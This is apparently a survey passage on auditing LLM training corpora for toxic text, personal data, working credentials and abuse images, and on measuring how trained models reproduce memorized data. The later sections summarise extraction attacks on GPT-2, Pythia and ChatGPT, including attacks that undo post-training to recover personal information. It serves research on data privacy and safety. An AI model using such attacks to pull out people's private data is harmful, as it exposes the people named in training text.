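### Why estimates differ more than tenfold

Earlier estimates of the harmful share of English web text range from 0.2% to nearly 18%. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) sampled 1% of the files in a crawl from late 2020, filtered them by language, and searched the remaining 5.8 million pages for words and phrases from a public list of hate terms. At least one term appeared on 17.8% of the pages, at least three on 6.4%, and at least ten on 1.2%, so the choice of threshold changed the estimate about fifteenfold. They used a threshold of three because single matches produced too many false positives.

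Two classifiers trained on posts from social media and web forums flagged 4.0% and 5.2% of the pages. These rates are close to the word list's 6.4%, but the methods often flagged different pages. The word list caught racial slurs. One classifier also caught debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages the other flagged were pornography describing violence against particular ethnic groups.

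GPT-4o rated only 0.2% of Common Crawl pages as toxic for hate and violence, at most a twentieth of any of these three estimates. Its instructions put news and history in the topical category and pornography in a separate one. It also missed 39% of the hateful pages in the hand-labelled test, but those misses account for only a small part of the gap.

Meta's estimate for Llama 2 is just as low, but for a different reason. Touvron and colleagues ran a classifier on a 10% sample of the corpus and found that about 0.2% of the English documents scored 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Meta had chosen not to remove toxic text, so cleaning doesn't explain the low figure. The classifier was trained on ToxiGen, a set of short machine-written statements about minority groups, so it was poorly suited to finding drug guides or dangerous diets. Meta also scored each document as the average of its lines'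 scores. A forum page with 10 lines of violent abuse that each score 0.95 and 40 lines of small talk that each score 0.02 would average 0.21 and count as harmless.

| Estimate by | Text | What counts as harmful | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, late 2020 | at least 1 hate term | 17.8% |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, late 2020 | at least 3 hate terms | 6.4% |
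| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, late 2020 | at least 10 hate terms | 1.2% |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, late 2020 | flagged by a hate speech classifier | 4.0% or 5.2% |
| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl | toxic, any of five harms | 4.1% |
| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl | toxic, hate and violence only | 0.2% |
| Touvron and colleagues | English part of Llama 2's corpus | average line score of at least 0.5 | 0.2% |

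Estimates made with a large language model instead of a classifier still depend on the choice of model, because models apply the same instructions differently. Mendu and colleagues refined their instructions on GPT-4o and then gave them to other models, which put those models at a disadvantage. Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages in the test, and Gemma 2 found 23%. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports similar differences between models on historical newspapers and books. Claude 3 Haiku tended to give higher toxicity ratings than human annotators, and GPT-3.5 often gave lower ones. Llama 3.1 came closest to the annotators but was still highly sensitive to any description of violence.

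Comparisons between corpora are more reliable when one team applies the same method to all of them. Luccioni and Viviano made such a comparison within their own sample, and their results support the explanation for FineWeb. They ranked pages by how well a language model trained on high-quality text could predict them. Keeping only the third that the model predicted best reduced the share of pages with ten or more sexual terms from 0.73% to 0.08%. The share with hate speech barely changed, falling from 4.0% to 3.5% by one classifier and rising from 5.2% to 5.8% by the other.

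### Content too rare for a sample

Even a million pages are too few for very rare content. Suppose that one document in 10 million contains workable instructions for making a nerve agent. The chance that a random sample of a million documents includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

The sample would therefore probably contain no such instructions. But a corpus of 15 trillion tokens has about 21 billion documents at 700 tokens each, and roughly 2,000 of them would contain such instructions.

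Researchers would need a sample of about 30 million documents to have a 95% chance of catching even one such document. If a sample of a million contains none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in a million, which would still allow for some 64,000 such documents in the same corpus. These figures assume a classifier that detects the instructions every time they appear.

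### Full-text indexes

Someone who can guess the wording of harmful text can search the whole corpus instead of sampling it. A full-text index lists the documents and positions where each word occurs. To find a phrase, the search software compares the lists for its words and keeps the documents where those words appear next to each other, so it does not have to reread the corpus.

In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built such indexes for 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text. The text came from a version of FineWeb2 filtered for the Swiss model Apertus. FineWeb2 is a companion to FineWeb that covers more than a thousand languages. Most kinds of search took less than a fifth of a second on average, but searches that allowed for misspellings took up to 3.5 seconds.

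The number of results depends on the kind of search, much as the share of pages counted as toxic depends on the threshold. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy searched the Swiss German text for 53 offensive German terms. On average, a term had 15 results when only its exact form counted, 21 when other endings also counted, 210 when any one word of a longer phrase was enough, and 520 when the search allowed spelling variations.

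A matching phrase is also weak evidence that a document is harmful. The top results for "halt die Fresse", a rude German phrase for "shut up", included a collection of sayings, a parody encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. Of the top five exact matches for "vaccines cause autism" in part of an English corpus, one argued that vaccines do cause autism. The others were a blog that answered "No" to the question of whether they do, a report of court rulings that rejected the claim, and two items about lawsuits in which parents had made it.

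The same researchers, with a larger team, then indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train the Apertus model (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld et al., 2025, *Getting Your Indices in a Row*). The project used less than 0.1% of the computing power that training Apertus took, so computing requirements are no longer a good reason for a developer to leave a corpus unsearched.

The team searched for slurs, obscenities and 17 chemicals taken from a book on chemical weapons. The English list of obscenities produced 662 million hits, including 252 million for "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", which also appear in medical advice, law and news.

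The French list produced 203 million hits, and 94% of them came from three words, "con", "péter" and "bitte". "Con" also means "with" in Italian and Spanish, and "bitte" means "please" in German. The search may have covered text in all languages, which would explain why the French total is eleven times the Italian one. If so, most of these hits are not obscene.

Most of the roughly 3 million English hits for chemicals were for common ones such as glycerine and nitric acid. However, some rare names closely tied to chemical weapons turned up in substantial numbers in other languages. The counts don't show whether those pages contain instructions or other material, such as the text of a disarmament treaty, but a filter built on English terms would miss pages it should examine.

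The counts can't support the team's conclusion that harmful content is less common in languages with little text online. The list for Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria, had 22 terms and produced about 100 hits, whereas the English list had 403 terms and was matched against far more text.

An index is most useful for content whose wording is known in advance. If the 2,000 documents about a nerve agent share an unusual chemical name, a search can find all of them in the indexed text, and people or a large model can then read each one. A search cannot find harmful text that contains none of the search terms, or any text in the 43% of Apertus's training tokens that are outside the index.

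### Spam in Chinese corpora

In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to search for unwanted text without a word list. They began with evidence that spam had already reached commercial models. Many of the longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary were phrases from pornography, gambling and scam sites, and users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex had reported gambling phrases in the middle of its output.

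Their method relies on how a tokenizer gets its vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, the usual procedure, starts with single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit, and repeats this many thousands of times. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole phrase can become a single token if enough pages repeat it. The vocabulary of a tokenizer trained on a sample of a corpus therefore lists the corpus's most common phrases, including slang that no word list contains yet.

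Zhang and colleagues trained tokenizers on samples from 11 open Chinese corpora. They ran a web search for each token and gave the results to a language model, which sorted the tokens into ordinary content, adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and "anomalous" fragments. The model's labels matched expert labels 97% of the time. The researchers classed every category except ordinary content as pollution. Pollution made up 83% of OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus, and 25% of mC4, the multilingual version of C4. It made up less than 1% of five corpora whose developers had selected or cleaned Chinese text more carefully.

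These percentages cover only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, weighted by how often they occur, and are not shares of pages. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters, so the measure excludes much of ordinary prose but counts every repetition of a slogan that appears on thousands of spam pages. It probably overstates how much of the text is spam, but it can still be used to compare corpora.

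The contrast between corpora suggests that cleaning works. According to *GlotCC* (2024), OSCAR's developers label adult sites but leave it to users to remove them, partly because the blocklist also contains harmless sites. Anyone who trains a model on OSCAR's Chinese text without using the labels to filter it will therefore include the adult content. CulturaX, which combines and filters text from OSCAR and mC4, had only 3.4% pollution.

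The researchers also examined one crawl from Common Crawl for each year, always from February:

| Share of longer Chinese tokens | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollution | 35% | 62% | 63% | 35% | 38% | 80% |
| Adult content | 25% | 55% | 56% | 28% | 31% | 69% |
| Gambling | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

With one crawl per year, it is hard to tell whether a change is a trend or only reflects which sites the crawler happened to visit. The size of the changes still matters to developers, because a filter tuned on the 2025 crawl would have had to handle twice as much pollution a year later.

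The vocabulary also changes quickly. Of all the adult terms found in either of two consecutive years, only about 20% appeared in both, compared with 48% for ordinary terms, so a filter that relies on a fixed word list will soon be out of date. Some terms are harmless separately but not together. The Chinese for "Philippines" and a phrase that can mean "apply for a PhD" combine to form the name of a gambling brand.

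The figures from Zhang and colleagues do not measure hate speech or dangerous instructions, which they say require an analysis of whole sentences or documents. The figures therefore do not contradict *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024), which reports a toxicity score of zero for 97.4% of its texts. Zhang and colleagues' method also does not transfer easily to English. A test on English text found only 413 suspicious tokens, compared with 76,404 for Chinese, mainly because English spam phrases consist of several words, which a tokenizer keeps separate.

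### An AI agent's audit of Slovak text

FineWeb2's developers applied one filtering recipe to all its languages and could not test each language. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent look for systematic faults in FineWeb2's 26.5 million Slovak documents. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, could count and search freely but read at most 300 documents. Its instructions named no particular fault. For each fault it found, it had to write a database rule that selects the affected documents, so that others could count them exactly and check later versions of the corpus.

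Three runs, costing $2.21 to $2.84 each, produced seven rules. A native speaker then judged a mix of random documents and documents the rules had selected, without knowing which were which. For six of the rules, between 53% and 100% of the selected documents were junk or not properly Slovak, against 8% of the random ones. The seventh rule did no better than chance.

The largest problem was a machine-generated content farm, a network of sites that exist to attract search traffic. Its 1.4 million documents made up 5.3% of the Slovak documents and 12.3% of the words. The farm hardly existed before 2022, but in early 2023 it supplied 39% of the Slovak documents in one crawl. Its pages passed the language filter because the text looked like good Slovak, and deduplication didn't remove them because no two were similar enough to count as duplicates. Three overlapping rules caught adult spam, which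 made up at most 0.39% of the corpus, and two caught text that was wholly or partly Czech.

Giving the model selected documents worked better than the agent for finding faults. When Šuppa and colleagues gave the same model 300 documents that the pipeline had been least sure were Slovak, it produced four rules that passed the check, for $1.03, while the best agent run produced three. Even a random sample of 300 documents was enough to reveal the content farm, since about 16 of them would belong to it. The agent's advantage was that it also measured each fault across the whole corpus. Running all seven rules on 26.5 million documents takes 0.7 seconds, whereas having the model classify every document would cost at least $12,000.

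This approach finds large patterns. Even the smallest fault that the native speaker confirmed covered 0.12% of the corpus, or about 32,000 documents. The audit measured only how many of the selected documents were faulty, so it doesn't show how much adult spam or Czech text the rules missed. Most of what it found was junk rather than toxic text.

The Slovak and Chinese results suggest that developers cannot assume the 2% to 4% that Mendu and colleagues measured applies to languages other than English. The 1.4 million farm documents would make up less than 0.01% of an English corpus of 21 billion documents, but they contain one in eight words of FineWeb2's smaller Slovak corpus. The same filters would probably let through propaganda from a similar network of sites. A toxicity filter trained on Slovak could also miss abuse in Czech pages labelled as Slovak.

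## Searches for personal data, passwords and illegal images

Researchers can count some kinds of unwanted content without judging what a text means. An email address has a fixed format, a login attempt shows whether a password works, and software can recognise a known photograph by its digital fingerprint. These checks leave less room for disagreement than deciding whether an article promotes starvation.

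A search for such items gives a minimum. If it produces M matches with precision P and recall R, the number of genuine items in the corpus is

N = M × P / R

Researchers can estimate P by checking some of the matches. They seldom know R, because that requires knowing what the search missed. But R cannot be more than 1, so N is at least M × P. This minimum covers only the items the search was built to find, so researchers cannot use a search for American phone numbers to estimate how many French ones a corpus contains.

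### Email addresses and phone numbers

For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues searched ten English corpora for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They used regular expressions, as FineWeb's developers did for masking, and added rules to exclude common false matches. For example, a number doesn't count as a phone number if "ISBN" appears within 50 characters of it. For most corpora, they checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, then multiplied the total matches by the share that were correct.

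One of the corpora was RedPajama, an attempt to reproduce the training data of the first Llama. Elazar and colleagues found about 35 million email addresses and 70 million phone numbers in its roughly one trillion tokens. They checked 100 of each, and all of the email addresses and 94 of the phone numbers were genuine. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3% among the email addresses.

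The table gives results for six of the corpora, including The Stack, a collection of computer code, and the English part of mC4. The rates are recalculated from the counts because the paper's rates for C4, mC4 and OSCAR do not match its token totals.

| Corpus | Tokens (billions) | Email addresses (millions) | Email addresses per million tokens | Phone numbers (millions) | Phone numbers per million tokens |
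|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 1,024 | 35.2 | 34 | 70.3 | 69 |
| C4 | 154 | 7.6 | 50 | 19.7 | 128 |
| The Pile | 286 | 19.9 | 70 | 38.0 | 133 |
| mC4, English | 2,703 | 201 | 74 | 4,068 | 1,505 |
| OSCAR | 476 | 62.8 | 132 | 107 | 225 |
| The Stack | 1,526 | 4.3 | 3 | 45.5 | 30 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that mC4 had the most personal data per token. The corrected rates support this for phone numbers, but OSCAR has more email addresses per token.

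The phone number counts for mC4 and The Stack are much less certain than those for RedPajama. About a third of the mC4 matches that the researchers checked were not phone numbers, including a ten-digit figure for a computer's memory in bytes. In The Stack, 91 of the 100 matches they checked were not phone numbers.

These figures also count appearances rather than people. About half of RedPajama's documents are exact duplicates, so many addresses appear more than once. Some addresses belong to companies or government offices. C4 contains a set of nearly identical pages from a reverse phone lookup site, each about a different number.

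At RedPajama's rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 500 million email addresses and a billion phone numbers. This is an illustration, because nobody has counted them in such a corpus and the rate varies widely. C4's rate would give about 740 million email addresses and OSCAR's about 2 billion. Masking addresses, as FineWeb's developer did, would leave few in the standard format. Elazar and colleagues counted whole words and punctuation marks as tokens. Llama 3's tokens are shorter, so 15 trillion of them contain less text and probably fewer addresses.

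### Illness, disability and criminal records

Many privacy laws protect facts such as an illness or a conviction more strictly than an email address, which reveals little about its owner on its own. Unlike email addresses, these facts have no fixed format. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, looked for them in Japanese web text. Japanese law lists 11 kinds of sensitive information, including a person's race, creed, medical history and criminal record. A text counts as sensitive only if it links such information to an identifiable person.

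The researchers sampled 2.61 million texts from a corpus based on Common Crawl. A name-recognition model found people's names in 1.06 million of them. Two small language models then searched those texts for sensitive information, and 2,373 were flagged by both. A larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, confirmed 1,216, with manual corrections where its output was unusable. Of these, 377 concerned medical history, 316 concerned disability, and 261 concerned suspects, convicts or victims of crime. Two annotators who checked these three groups agreed with 90% of the labels on average.

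The 1,216 texts come to about one in 2,100. At that rate, the full corpus of 184 million texts would contain about 86,000. The true number is probably several times higher, because the search favored precision over recall. One of the small models had flagged 72,262 texts by itself, and 11 of the 100 checked by hand were correct. That implies about 7,900 genuine cases, over six times the final count. With such a small sample, the figure could be anywhere from about 4,500 to 13,500, but even the low end is well above 1,216. Texts that identify someone by address or job title, without a name, would add to the total.

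Minamoto and colleagues also trained classifiers fast enough to run on a whole corpus. The best scored above 95% for both precision and recall on the labelled texts. On other web texts with names, however, the annotators judged only 45% to 47% of its flags correct. For two faster classifiers, the figures were 31% and about 22%.

Most of the false alarms covered medicine, crime or disability without revealing anything sensitive about an identifiable person. The classifiers had learned to recognise these topics, but not to detect whether the text linked them to someone. They would probably flag both the Ohio woman's post about her brother's bipolar disorder and a hospital's page that describes the condition and names the head psychiatrist. Even gpt-oss-120b was right only about 70% of the time in this test.

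Better classifiers also require more computation. The researchers estimate that the fastest could process all 184 million texts within a day on eight processor cores, while the best would need more than a month on eight GPUs. They suggest a cascade in which a stronger model checks only the texts that a fast classifier flags.

### Identity documents and faces in image datasets

Searches of text miss private information that appears in pictures. DataComp CommonPool, a dataset released in 2023, pairs 12.8 billion images with captions from web pages that Common Crawl archived between 2014 and 2022. The dataset is a table of links and captions, and users download the images from the original websites.

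For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million image-caption pairs. They ran text-recognition software on the images, searched the extracted text and the captions for keywords and personal data, and then inspected the flagged images by eye. They found passports, driver's licences, social security numbers, and credit cards with names and security codes. One photograph showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

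The most detailed count was of résumés. A keyword search produced 3,634 images that the researchers could download, of which 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. The researchers matched 168 of these to a person online, for example through a LinkedIn profile that shared at least three details with the document. Some of these résumés included home addresses, disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

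The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so 168 résumés imply about 168,000 in total. The count would typically vary by about 13, the square root of 168, from one random sample to another. Hong and colleagues allowed for about two and a half times that variation, which gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000. They used a wider margin than is usual for 95% confidence because they were making several estimates at once. If all 805 documents belonged to real people, the total would be about 805,000.

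CommonPool's download software blurs faces by default, using the output of a free face detector. To test it, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's commercial detector on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Amazon's detector found a face and the free one found none. A manual check confirmed real human faces in 854, which implies

854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

in the full dataset, with a range of 100 to 119 million. Most of these faces covered less than 400 pixels, the area of a square 20 pixels wide, so they would be hard to recognise. A name appeared in the image or caption in 52 cases, and 48 images showed children.

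About 102,000 images in the audited sample also had location tags in the hidden data saved by the camera. Of the tags that the researchers rechecked, 28.6% gave exact coordinates. At that rate, the full dataset would include about 29 million images with exact coordinates.

The ranges account only for sampling error, and not for documents in languages other than English, text that the software misread, or faces that both detectors missed. More than a fifth of the links no longer worked when Hong and colleagues tried them in April 2025, although people who downloaded the dataset earlier may still have the images. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times by then, but it is unclear whether any commercial model was trained on CommonPool.

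### Working passwords and access keys

For passwords and access keys, software can test each match by trying to log in. Truffle Security, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, has done this on three large collections:

| Collection | Amount scanned | Working credentials | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, December 2024 | 2.67 billion web pages | 11,908 | Leon |
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | 187 million files | 221,303 | Ayrey |
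| The Stack v3, code from GitHub | 58.5 billion files | 543,699 | Truffle Security |

The company benefits when such numbers cause alarm, and outsiders cannot easily check them because it withholds the keys and their locations. But the login test rules out false matches that inflate the counts from pattern searches, such as random strings and made-up keys in tutorials. It also excludes credentials that no longer work, which a model could memorize just as easily but nobody could use.

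*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search of about 815,000 dataset repositories, of which 670,000 were scanned without errors. The search found 221,303 credentials in 6,003 datasets, less than 1% of the total. Despite the paper's title, many of these datasets may never have been used to train a model, since anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face.

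Among corpora built for pretraining, The Stack and its copies contained 51,571 working keys, and the Dolma family contained 28,110. The two counts overlap because keys from The Stack also appear in Dolma 3.

The credentials varied enormously in value, and a single key in a corpus can expose far more personal data than the corpus itself contains. Thousands of the credentials opened databases, but the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes, and many had names like "test". Others were more dangerous. Ayrey reports 223 GitHub keys that would let someone change the code in their owners' repositories, and one credential that gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people.

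Of the working credentials, 44% appeared in more than one dataset. Someone had pasted one key into a ChatGPT conversation, a public collection of chat logs included that conversation, and the key ended up in 1,131 datasets. Deleting the key from one dataset would have little effect, but its owner can make every copy useless by cancelling it.

Even a count of tested credentials depends on how the scan works. Ayrey reports 3,343 working keys for Amazon's cloud service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*, citing another Truffle report from a short time later, gives 8,482 on Hugging Face. Both figures may be correct as minimums.

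Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reports working credentials on 2.76 million pages of Common Crawl's raw archive, or about one page in 970. One key for a website that rates neighbourhoods appeared 57,029 times. Despite the title, Leon did not scan DeepSeek's corpus.

The most common leaks were keys for the email service Mailchimp, which web developers had left in forms and JavaScript. Text extraction removes most of this code, so a filtered corpus should contain far fewer of these keys, though some would survive, for instance in tutorials that display code on the page.

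Code corpora offer less protection, because the files that contain the keys are the training text. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) covers The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public repositories assembled for training language models. The median credential had been public for 784 days. By default, GitHub now blocks programmers from publishing recognised types of keys, but 51.8% of the working credentials were of types that the block doesn't cover. A developer who filtered the corpus with the same patterns would also miss those credentials.

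The number of working credentials per million files rose from 3.72 for files last changed in 2014 to 11.62 for those last changed in 2025. Programmers may be leaking more credentials, but the timing of the test could also produce a rise by itself. Truffle Security tested all the credentials in July 2026, when owners had had about 12 years to cancel those from 2014 and less than two to cancel those from 2025. If owners cancel credentials at a steady pace, older files will contain fewer working ones even if the rate of leaks never changed.

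### How fingerprints identify known abuse images

Researchers need a different method for photographs of child sexual abuse because they can't legally collect and inspect them. Child-protection organisations keep lists of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of photographs that investigators have confirmed as abuse. If the hash of an image in a dataset is on one of these lists, the image is almost certainly one of those photographs.

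The strictest kind of hash identifies only exact copies, because changing one pixel produces a completely different number. A perceptual hash also recognises copies that someone has resized or compressed. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers. Resizing a picture changes only a few of these answers, while two unrelated pictures differ in about half.

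Suppose that the software accepts a match when at most four answers differ. If the answers for unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, the chance of a false match would be

(1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴

The five numbers in brackets give the number of ways in which zero, one, two, three or four answers can differ. Checking 5 billion pictures against a list of a million hashes takes 5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, which would produce about 180 false matches. Real pictures are less random than coin tosses, so this simple hash would produce more false matches than that. Professional tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA use more detailed hashes, but a person still needs to confirm the matches.

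### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory used hashes to search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5 billion links to captioned images. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on parts of the dataset. The search, reported in Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), confirmed at least 1,008 instances, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers had checked only part of the dataset and that it probably contained thousands more.

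A random sample of a million images would have had about an 18% chance of including any of the 1,008 abuse images. Hashes made the search possible, but they could identify only images that investigators already knew about and that were still online during the search.

LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it down in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the abuse material that the search had found. The new version protected later users but did not affect models already trained on the images or copies already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had such material unless they had taken "extraordinary measures". Fortune (2023) reported that the Observatory advised people who had built datasets from LAION-5B to delete them or get help cleaning them.

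CommonPool came from the same web archive as LAION-5B and overlaps substantially with it. Hong and colleagues searched CommonPool for personal data, so their audit cannot be used to estimate how much abuse material the dataset contains.

### Why the law limits who may search

Because possessing abuse images is illegal, researchers cannot estimate a search's precision by looking at 100 matches, as Elazar and colleagues did with email addresses. An organisation with legal authority to handle the images has to confirm the matches. Researchers without that authority also cannot collect examples to train a classifier that might recognise new abuse images.

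Computing an image's hash usually requires downloading the image. CommonPool's table already lists a hash for each image, so an organisation could compare these with a list of the same kind of hash for known illegal images, without downloading any images. But the organisations that keep such lists share them only with vetted partners, because offenders could use them to learn which of their files investigators already recognise.

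Privacy law can also restrict searches for sensitive text. Minamoto and colleagues could label medical histories and criminal records without consent because Japanese law makes an exception for academic research. A company generally needs a person's consent to acquire such information, but it cannot ask for consent until it knows whose information its corpus contains. The researchers have kept their labelled texts private, so other developers would have to label their own to train a similar classifier.

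## What trained models reproduce from their training data

A search can show that a phone number is in a corpus, but not whether a model trained on that corpus will repeat it. To find out, researchers prompt the trained model and compare its output with the training text.

Memorization means a model's parameters store specific training text, beyond what the model has learned about language in general. Extraction means getting the model to output memorized text, and a model can store a passage that nobody ever extracts. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) calls memorization a fact about the model and extraction a fact about its outputs.

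Researchers could detect memorization by training the same model twice, with and without a passage, and comparing how well each version predicts that passage. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this counterfactual memorization and notes that retraining a model for every passage takes too much compute. Most studies therefore rely on extraction.

### The standard test

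In the usual test, the tester splits 100 tokens of known training text in half and gives the model the first 50, called the prefix. The model continues the text by greedy decoding, which means that at each step it outputs the token to which it assigns the highest probability. The passage counts as extractable if the model's next 50 tokens, about 37 words, exactly match the original. Google and Meta have reported results from tests of this kind for their Gemini and Llama models.

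If the Ohio woman's post about her brother were in a model's training corpus, a tester could give the model the 50 tokens before his mobile number and see whether it outputs the number.

Greedy decoding gives the same output every time, so a passage either passes the test or fails it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can mislead, using a model from Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. The model got the first 36 tokens of one continuation right but ranked the correct 37th token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose a wrong token there and did not return to the correct text, so the passage failed the test.

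Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, favoring the more probable ones. With this kind of sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly.

### The chance of a match over many tries

The probability p of an exact match in one try is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn. The chance of at least one match in n independent tries is one minus the chance that they all fail:

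P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p of a match on a single try is 0.162, six tries give a 65% chance of at least one match and 17 tries give 95%. With p = 0.001, 17 tries give less than 2%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 tries. Researchers can calculate p from the model's token probabilities in a single pass instead of running these tries. Open-weight models provide those probabilities, but commercial services usually don't.

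Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of The Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from one with 12 billion. With enough samples, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. But the greedy rate can overstate how much a user would extract in only a few attempts. The smaller model needed more than 17 samples per passage before 1.3% of the passages had a 50% chance of appearing.

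Repeated attempts to extract private data matter because an attacker can often check the results elsewhere, for example by calling each of 50 different phone numbers a model produced.

### The first extractions from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes an early extraction of training data from OpenAI's GPT-2. The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each and inspected 1,800 to which the model assigned unusually high probability. Of these, 604 contained text copied verbatim from the training data, according to the researchers' blog post, quoted in Schneier's *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2* (2021).

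Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* that at least 0.1% of GPT-2's samples reproduce text from its training data. They call this "a very conservative estimate" because they did not inspect 598,200 of the samples. When they gave GPT-2 a short piece of web text, it continued with one man's work address, email address, phone number and fax number.

ChatGPT was harder to test because post-training had taught it to answer questions instead of continuing text, and because OpenAI had not published the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that made the chatbot output long stretches of web text instead of its usual answers. The researchers assembled a large collection of web text as a stand-in for the training data and counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 tokens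 exactly matched text in that collection. Xiong and colleagues report that the attack produced up to 150 times as much training text as ordinary questions did.

*Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, an article on the news site 404 Media, quotes the researchers' paper as finding that 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorized personal data, including phone numbers, street addresses and birthdays. This rate applies to outputs from the attack, not to ordinary conversations.

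In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples with two attacks that undid the effects of post-training. Post-training can therefore make a model less likely to output memorized text without removing that text from its parameters.

### Contact details by model size

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured how often models complete contact details from their training data. They checked 1,750 possible items from The Pile by hand and found 483 genuine email addresses, IP addresses and North American phone numbers. They gave six Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. Under greedy decoding, the largest model reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest 2.7%.

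| Model size (parameters) | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 2.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 4.2% |

The last column combines phone numbers with and without a country code, which the paper reports separately. The percentages imply that there were 142 in total, of which the largest model reproduced six. With counts this small, the column shows no clear trend.

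Some of the matches may be guesses. If the preceding text names Maria Lopez and her employer, a model might produce maria.lopez@ followed by the company's domain without having memorized the address. It could also copy the address if it appears earlier in the same text. Subramani and colleagues did not run the test on contact details from outside the training data, which would have shown how often such guesses succeed.

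The Pythia models are also small by current standards. Their corpus is about a fortieth the size of Llama 3's, so these rates may not apply to newer models.

The same paper casts doubt on an earlier count of phone numbers in The Pile. Elazar and colleagues had estimated 38 million, but almost none of the numbers their detector flagged in the new audit were genuine phone numbers. Subramani and colleagues estimate that The Pile contains about 307,000 North American phone numbers.

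### Extraction across languages

Models can also reproduce memorized English text when prompted in another language. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) collected English web passages from The Pile that preceded 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. A language model then translated the passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish. A check of 600 translated samples found no copies online, so the tested models had probably not seen the translations.

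The table shows how many items three of the seven models reproduced. The percentages compare the French count with the English one.

| Model | Emails, English | Emails, French | Handles, English | Handles, French | Phone numbers, English | Phone numbers, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 726 | 121 (17%) | 1,020 | 426 (42%) | 495 | 18 (4%) |
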